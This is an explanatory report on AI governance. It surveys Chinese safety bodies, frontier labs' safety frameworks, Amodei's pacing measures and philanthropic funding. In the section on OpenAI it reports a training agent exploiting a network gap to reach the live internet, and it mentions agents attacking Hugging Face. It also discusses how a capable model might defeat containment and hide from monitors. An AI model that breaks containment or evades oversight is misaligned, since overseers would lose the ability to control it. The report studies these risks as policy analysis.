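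Concordia publishes these results in Chinese and English, including those that embarrass Chinese companies. It has an interest in showing that cooperation is possible, but its newsletter also covers evidence to the contrary. Its silence on a politically sensitive subject would reveal little about its views, because an organisation in Beijing that depends on access to officials cannot criticise the Communist Party as freely as MIRI criticises the US government.

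### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025 Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, similar to the safety frameworks of Western companies. For each danger it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. A developer may release a model below the yellow line as normal, with continued monitoring. Between the lines, the developer should add safeguards and restrict who can use the model. Above the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

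The laboratory then tested about 20 Chinese and Western models. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The testers could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, noted that the findings resembled those of Western labs, and that models trained to reason were more capable and less safe. The tested models are now well over a year old, so the results are a better guide to what the laboratory considers dangerous than to today's risk.

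The framework draws on what the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law, which holds that capability and safety should advance at the same pace, along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. This is more a slogan than a law, because capability and safety have no common unit and the angle depends on the scale of the axes. The red lines are more useful because they define when a developer should stop. But the framework is voluntary, and the laboratory can suspend only its own models.

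### Which bodies can decide anything

Newcomers meet a confusing number of Chinese organisations. Most of those that talk to foreigners about catastrophic risk cannot make rules.

| Organisation | Ties to the state | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Private, but its founder advises official bodies | Its own research and advice |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Government-backed association led by prominent scientists | Nothing binding on companies |
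| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institute | Its own models and tests |
| Tsinghua University's institutes | Parts of a state university | Nothing binding, but they advise officials |
| CAICT | Think tank inside the industry ministry | How it runs its own tests, which companies sign up for |
| TC260 | Official standards committee that the internet regulator supervises | The content of technical standards |
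| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Intergovernmental body that China initiated | Joint work among its members |

CnAISDA, founded in February 2025, is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who has warned of "existential risks" from AI, and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) argues that the government probably backs CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and that this role is in tension with the leadership's immediate priority of economic growth through AI.

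Shanghai AI Laboratory has more influence than its formal powers suggest. It co-authors about a tenth of the safety papers that Concordia counts, and its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. His vice-chairs come from state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

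Foreigners often encounter two institutes at Tsinghua. The Institute for AI International Governance works on policy, and the Center for International Security and Strategy works on relations with other powers. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, has argued that the United States and China should build trust to address existential risks. According to an article on the center's website, the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, another Chinese AI company, have begun to discuss AGI in public.

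WAICO was only a proposal in 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its headquarters are in Shanghai and its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. That aim does not amount to the power to inspect a data centre or limit a training run. The United States has not joined.

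The government bodies with real power have priorities other than frontier risks. According to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security prioritise control, while the planning and industry ministries prioritise speed. The people who worry about frontier risks appear to have much less authority than either group. Lee works for an American think tank concerned with competition against China, but this account fits the behaviour of Chinese companies, which usually worry more immediately about penalties for politically sensitive content than about a future threshold for dangerous capabilities.

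China does have a regulatory system that could enforce a limit. It requires companies to test consumer AI products before release. In *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Tse, the host judged these rules stronger than any American requirement. If China's leadership decided to hold back frontier models, it could do so more easily than Washington could.

### What China has offered to limit

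MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo updated in October 2026, is a convenient collection of official statements. MIRI wants a halt and chose encouraging statements, so the exact wording matters.

Several official Chinese statements address the risk of losing control of AI. China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In September 2026, TC260 described a trend towards AI that improves itself and asked whether its speed and direction might go beyond human control. Ten months earlier, CAICT, a major state-affiliated think tank, had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia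 AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

These statements strongly suggest that Chinese officials have considered the danger. But none of the officials in the memo offers a specific limit on training, capability or pace. Yi Zeng, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, comes closest, but he does not speak for the government. The statements are also ambiguous. As Lee points out, the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and when Xi asks for human control of AI, he may partly mean the Party's control.

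The agreements so far are modest:

- In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.
- In September 2026 the two governments established a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They also plan to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
- In November 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is the US treasury secretary's account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

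All of these concern how governments use AI or what they tell each other, and none would stop either country from building a more capable model.

When American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". The ministry was responding to executives; the US government has not offered a slowdown and has shown no interest in doing so. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on its security risks.

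China has therefore signalled that it will talk, exchange warnings and keep people in charge of weapons, but not that it will limit frontier AI. Its public statements don't show how it would respond to a serious American offer to slow down together.

### Leadership and rapid adoption

China's industrial policy favours rapid adoption of AI. Under its "AI+" initiative, the government wants adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In a September 2026 essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, began his account of AI's dangers with hostile forces who might use fake videos to cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology, but not slower development. Since 2019, the armed forces have also had a formal goal of "intelligentization", meaning the use of AI throughout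 warfare.

Rapid adoption is compatible with a limit on the most capable models, since a country can put existing AI into every factory without training a superintelligence. Plan A relies on this distinction. China's support for open models is harder to reconcile with a limit, because no later agreement can recall a model that anyone has been able to download. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is using open-source AI to court other countries.

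China's interest in AI safety may also come partly from a wish to lead. A former Biden administration official told ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the subject "a cold shoulder", but changed its approach when it realised that the world expected the two strongest countries to show leadership and that talking had little downside. This makes Chinese statements about safety weaker evidence of fear. A deal is still possible, because a government that wants a reputation for responsibility would risk it by breaking its word.

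China may also want concessions in return for cooperation. At the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that the two sides expected different conversations.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks, but raises the more basic objection that the Party's political goals tightly constrain Chinese companies and scientists. An agreement among researchers may therefore reveal little about what the state will do. This is a good reason to give more weight to the standards committee and the ministries than to statements scientists sign.

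### Where Chinese and Western researchers meet

Much of the contact happens through unofficial "Track II" dialogues, in which experts talk without committing their governments. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, senior scientists from both countries agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Such statements can do little to constrain AI companies, most of which now use AI to improve AI.

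Researchers also meet at the World AI Conference, where Concordia's 2026 safety forum included Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen. Tse attended Singapore's AI conference in 2025, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), and helps steer the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report (Bengio 2026), whose advisory panel includes a member nominated by China. The panel gives only technical feedback and does not endorse any policy.

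In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI in San Francisco and met other companies in New York and Washington. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that, according to Ng, the American researchers were particularly interested in whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Such meetings cannot produce a treaty, but they could prevent the next official delegations from arriving to discuss different things, as they did in Geneva.

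### Organisations in other countries

Organisations elsewhere mostly have to deal with models that American and Chinese companies build. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026), a study from the British nonprofit Arcadia Impact and The Future Society, found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were binding law. Outside the EU, none required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the public testing bodies could act on what they found. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that such countries should concentrate on how people use AI, because they cannot control how others build it. Schwab and colleagues think these countries can do somewhat more, such as closing gaps in their own laws and building the testing and reporting systems that an international agreement would need. Singapore already offers neutral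 ground for meetings, and Bengio leads research on safer AI from Montreal. People outside the US and China will probably have more influence through work like this than by lobbying their own parliaments to halt the AI race, because their countries are not in it.

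## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: strategy inside the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build many of the world's most capable AI models. They make AI strategy whenever they decide what to train, when to release it and how much to tell outsiders. Think tanks and campaigners can only try to influence those decisions. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, makes the Claude models and went public in November 2026. Google owns DeepMind.

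All three companies also employ people who study strategy, such as Allan Dafoe at Google DeepMind, Jack Clark at Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI. Clark and Pachocki both helped write the 2026 paper on intelligence explosions. Some of the policies these people study would cost their employers money.

### Thresholds and what they trigger

Each company has its own safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has reduced the risks enough. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The 2025 version sets the Critical level for cybersecurity at roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

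In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). One reason, disclosed in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold. The other was the attack on Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks later. The framework allows a launch once the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, top management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

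OpenAI can also change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, under a clause that AINews quoted in 2025. GovAI researchers have raised concerns that such clauses could let one careless company lower everyone's standards. OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act. It can't waive those legal duties, even if a competitor is careless.

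Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and tests its models regularly to get some warning before they reach these levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The second change matters because an intelligence explosion would probably begin with unreleased models. Dafoe's team at the company works on dangerous capabilities, governance and planning for more advanced AI.

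Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a company that pauses alone may just fall behind less careful rivals, but the change removed the strongest consequence of a model crossing a threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it had relied on its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled in speed. After the February change, meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to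 stop.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training for a second time, suspending all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that OpenAI had improved its security after the Hugging Face attack, but not enough. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, in environments without internet access, as Radar Digital reported in *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

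During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before companies continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models develop complicated new behaviour at each level of capability.

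OpenAI already had a safety case of some kind for the September run. It had assumed that the model had no route to the live internet and that monitoring would catch any escape. If two such safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, both will fail one time in 100. But a model clever enough to defeat the first safeguard may also be good at hiding from the second, in which case both could fail close to one time in ten. A good safety case therefore has to show that its safeguards would not fail together.

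OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out its current safeguards. A model needs a review before staff can use it and another before release. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are sensible precautions against another escape, but they don't limit how fast OpenAI's models improve.

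### Amodei's five measures

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to think that slowing AI down made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from those available in 2023, so they would have had little use for the extra time. By September 2026, he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought that an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the risk.

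Amodei's September plan had three steps: external evaluators in every frontier company, coordination among companies and democratic governments, and coordination with authoritarian governments. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five legislative measures that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Under the first, companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they would publicly disclose serious incidents. Anthropic had long supported such assessments for models on the market. Extending them to training and internal use matters because OpenAI's agents broke out during tests and training, before any release.

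The second measure is mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations that they license. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could then block a model's release, internal use or training. In June, Amodei had already asked for mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous AI, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

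Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports the power to block, but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the science of risk assessment is too immature. An official might have to rely on estimates as uncertain as Righetti's for bioterrorism.

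Third, companies would have to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objected to the September version in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), pointing out that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November proposal partly addresses this objection, because a law would require the access and regulators could block a model based on the evaluators' findings.

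The fourth measure is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their successors without human involvement. Under the limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much each wait would delay AI progress.

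| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delays are short partly because a company can keep doing research with its previous model while it waits. The estimate for the longer period also assumes the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps. In August the AI Futures Project suggested a wait of nine months, at least three times as long as Amodei's.

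The fifth measure would limit the pace of the whole industry. Governments would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap is cruder but easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips, while nobody has a reliable way to measure whether safety has kept up with capability.

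This last measure would have to provide most of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted, because Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay the automation of AI research by only about two months.

Amodei also opposes broad preemption, which would stop states from passing stricter laws. He doesn't want compliance with the new law to protect companies from lawsuits either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points. These positions make it harder to dismiss the plan as regulatory capture, though Anthropic could probably afford compliance more easily than a new rival.

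### Slowing down without China

Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. To keep the American lead while companies slow down, he would tighten export controls on chips, block China's remote access to data centres and improve security at AI companies. He would also act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model.

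Lifland thinks this is the biggest gap in the plan. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the United States does not have that long a lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a deal with China, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

The two men disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If a year or two of careful work is enough, American companies might be able to do it while staying ahead. If it takes ten years, they can't, and better export controls would give them more time but still not enough.

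### What Anthropic is already doing

Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It is pausing the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and similar work, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. According to Parekh, Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

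Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues. Both could be right. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay can erase much of Anthropic's lead even if it barely delays dangerous capabilities.

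The 14-day wait has been received less well. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop the car. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous AI, so the waits would add up to 84 days.

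Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a much longer delay.

### How far the other companies agree

Other chief executives backed Amodei's September plan within hours, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed. The plan was easy to support because it called for limits on the pace of AI progress without specifying them. Hassabis's support does not show that he would accept a 90-day wait.

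*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting shortly before Amodei's September essay. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. This is one reason to prefer a law to a private agreement.

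Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's November essay. The proposal argues for continuing to build smarter AI, but with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would change over time. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. This requirement is close to Amodei's fifth measure.

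Downes (2026) notes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal refers to perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity usually means how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A score of eight means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. The measure is precise, but nobody knows at what score a model would be too capable for people to control. Downes concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits, which is fair as long as OpenAI can move the thresholds but too harsh if governments eventually fix them.

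The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from the title of an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if necessary, whereas Amodei's November measures would start slowing it now. But their proposal was more ambitious internationally, because Amodei's measures would bind only American companies, while an international effort could work on how governments check one another. Both Plan A and MIRI's halt need such checks.

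### Does a careful company make the race safer?

People who worry about AI disagree over whether they should help build it. Amodei defends building it as a way to start what he calls a "race to the top". He argues that a company that builds frontier AI carefully can show that good practices are workable, publish its safety methods and attract the best staff, so its rivals have to match it. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says that after a few of these messages, the companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

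He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices, and that even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example without being first. If so, Anthropic's good practices can bring benefits even if it doesn't have the strongest model, though those benefits may be smaller.

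Nobody has measured either effect, and both could be large and still cancel out. Suppose Anthropic's example reduces the danger from every company by a fifth, but the faster race increases it by a quarter. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the danger would be the same as it would have been without Anthropic.

Critics also question Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but observes that Anthropic was winning the race he complained about, and that he was not worried enough to postpone the company's stock market listing.

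The sharpest public attack came on 18 November, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. Its signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision on pauses. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Safety researchers and accelerationists both signed, presumably for different reasons, so the statement is better evidence of distrust than of agreement on what Anthropic should do. On Anthropic's first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

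### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon, who spoke at that protest, had resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

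One argument for leaving is that the companies need talented staff more than almost anything else. Even safety researchers with little influence over a company's plans make its products easier to sell and its promises easier to believe. Someone who resigns can also criticise the company publicly, as Coxon did.

Many people who share these worries have stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considers current models low-risk. The employees behind the July letter asked for a way to slow their own industry down, and governments would probably have paid less attention to the same number of outsiders. Anthropic is also expanding its alignment and security work, and if the most worried people leave, it may give those jobs to people less inclined to object.

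Whether a researcher should stay at one of these companies therefore depends on the job. Someone who can delay a release or report an incident to an outside evaluator has a much better reason to stay than someone whose work mainly makes the next model more capable. Working for a company that talks about safety gives the second researcher little basis for claiming to make AI safer.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

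If the race to the top works, rivals should adopt Anthropic's practices soon after Anthropic does. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, and the White House Accord followed later that month, which is consistent with this prediction. But the Hugging Face attack had given Anthropic's rivals another reason to accept outside scrutiny. OpenAI's first training pause began almost four weeks before Amodei called for pacing in his September essay, so his call cannot have prompted it.

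To test the opposite claim, researchers would need to know whether rivals bring training forward or cut safety tests after Anthropic releases a strong model. Evaluators with access like METR's could help to show this by comparing the rivals' internal schedules with the dates of Anthropic's releases. Resignations are harder to study because good people leaving may make a company's safety work worse, or they may leave because it is already getting worse.

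It would also help to see what Anthropic does when caution hurts its business. It has said it may extend its delay if it is not satisfied with the model's safety and security by January. If OpenAI releases a much more capable model before then, Anthropic will have a strong commercial reason to start training anyway. METR's team inside Anthropic could check whether the safety work was finished before training began.

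## Coefficient Giving and the political funds: who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. GovAI, Epoch AI and many other organisations that study AI companies rely on its grants. The couple who supply most of its money were early investors in Anthropic, and critics accuse Coefficient Giving's grantees of serving that company. AI companies, their staff and their investors put money into the November 2026 US midterm elections.

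### A Facebook fortune

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Coefficient began as a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Forbes reported in late 2025 that Good Ventures held about $10 billion and that Moskovitz had another $11 billion of his own. The couple say they want to give away the vast majority of it.

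Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation gave over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Good Ventures therefore supplied roughly four-fifths of the total. Its share of the AI money was probably higher, because many of the other donors give to causes such as global health and lead poisoning.

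Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient's staff investigate grants and recommend them to Good Ventures or to one of several other entities, which pays for them. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists four people on the board of the company that employs the grantmakers, including Tuna (the chair), Moskovitz and Berger. Tuna and Moskovitz's preferences can therefore decide who gets money, as with Forethought.

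### Over a billion dollars for AI in one year

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, which would bring the three-year total to over $1.5 billion. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

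As recently as March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. Coefficient gives two reasons for the rush: its staff increasingly think AI could transform the world within a few years, and they expect many new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same amount in two years.

Coefficient has traditionally chosen grants by what Berger calls a "marginalist" method, in which money should move between funds until an extra dollar does about as much good in each. This is easier to apply to malaria nets than to AI governance, where nobody can count the disasters that a grant prevented. Berger now wants staff to spend more time creating organisations that ought to exist, because some of the best past grants went to groups that Coefficient had helped to start. He also worries about funders who think they have all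 the answers and treat grantees like subcontractors.

Some applicants come through open calls such as *Request for Proposals*, which offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for work on AI policy, law, international coordination and strategy. A grantmaker investigates each proposal, and a typical grant now needs the active approval of only one other person. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

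Making grants quickly makes sense for a funder that expects powerful AI soon, but it leaves fewer people to notice a mistake or a conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grantmakers to list relatives, partners, close friends and financial interests that overlap with their work. The legal team can then call for an independent reviewer or take the grantmaker off the case. The published summary covers staff conflicts but does not mention the donors' investments.

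Several organisations would be much smaller without Coefficient, and some might not exist. Redwood Research, which develops ways to control AI models that may be misaligned, received $36 million in November 2025, and Coefficient's staff have since recommended giving it more than $70 million over two years. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Epoch AI is getting $68 million from Coefficient over three years, more than twice what it received in the previous four, and is roughly tripling its capacity. MATS, the mentoring programme, was a student side project with five fellows when Coefficient first supported it with $250,000 in 2019, and now takes around 100 people at a time.

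Most alternatives to Coefficient are smaller. They include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs funds for them. In October 2025, Coefficient acknowledged that it provided a large share of AI safety funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

### Tracing one newsletter's income

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, discloses enough about its funding for readers to follow the money back several steps.

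1. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, publishes Transformer.
2. Transformer names Coefficient as its primary funder. Longview has also donated to Tarbell, as has an employee of SecureBio.
3. Coefficient gets most of its money from Good Ventures.
4. Good Ventures' money comes mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. He and Tuna have also put their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, which Forbes does not name.

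Tarbell does not accept money from companies that develop frontier AI, and does not currently accept personal donations from their employees. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* sets out these rules in a footnote. The rules would exclude a donation from Anthropic, but they do not apply to a donor three steps up the funding chain who holds Anthropic shares.

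Very little Anthropic money can have reached Transformer by 2025. The stake was then worth an estimated $500 million, about 2% of the couple's $21 billion, and shares in a private company produce no cash until somebody sells them. But even unsold shares could have an indirect effect, because a foundation that expects them to be worth billions can afford to spend its other money faster.

### What connects Coefficient to Anthropic

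Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He also served as a non-voting board observer, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He told the newspaper in a statement that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety. They moved the stake into the nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes that this would let them put any significant return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

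Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. He led the work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy.

The board of Good Ventures, Coefficient's main source of money, has a less familiar tie to Anthropic. Good Ventures' *Governance* lists three members: Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital. Anthropic's announcement of its Series F funding round quotes Makan on behalf of ICONIQ, a lead investor, so his firm has a large interest in Anthropic's success.

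The stake must now be worth far more than $500 million. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. Even if the stake had gained nothing before February, that rise would have brought it to about $2 billion, ignoring any sales and the effect of new shares. Bass (2026), a critic who posted what he called an audit on X, put the stake at more than $7.7 billion in September and said it made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. If the foundation holds the stake and its other assets have not changed, $7.7 billion would be about 45% of the total, slightly under half, though the share may have passed half after the listing.

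### Do these groups serve Anthropic?

Bass argues that METR cannot judge Anthropic independently, because the organisations behind it depend on Anthropic's shares rising in value. He says the same money pays for journalists who spread alarm about AI and for evaluators who offer to deal with it, and that Anthropic gains from the publicity and regulation that suits it. Crozier (2026) made a similar charge three days later in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

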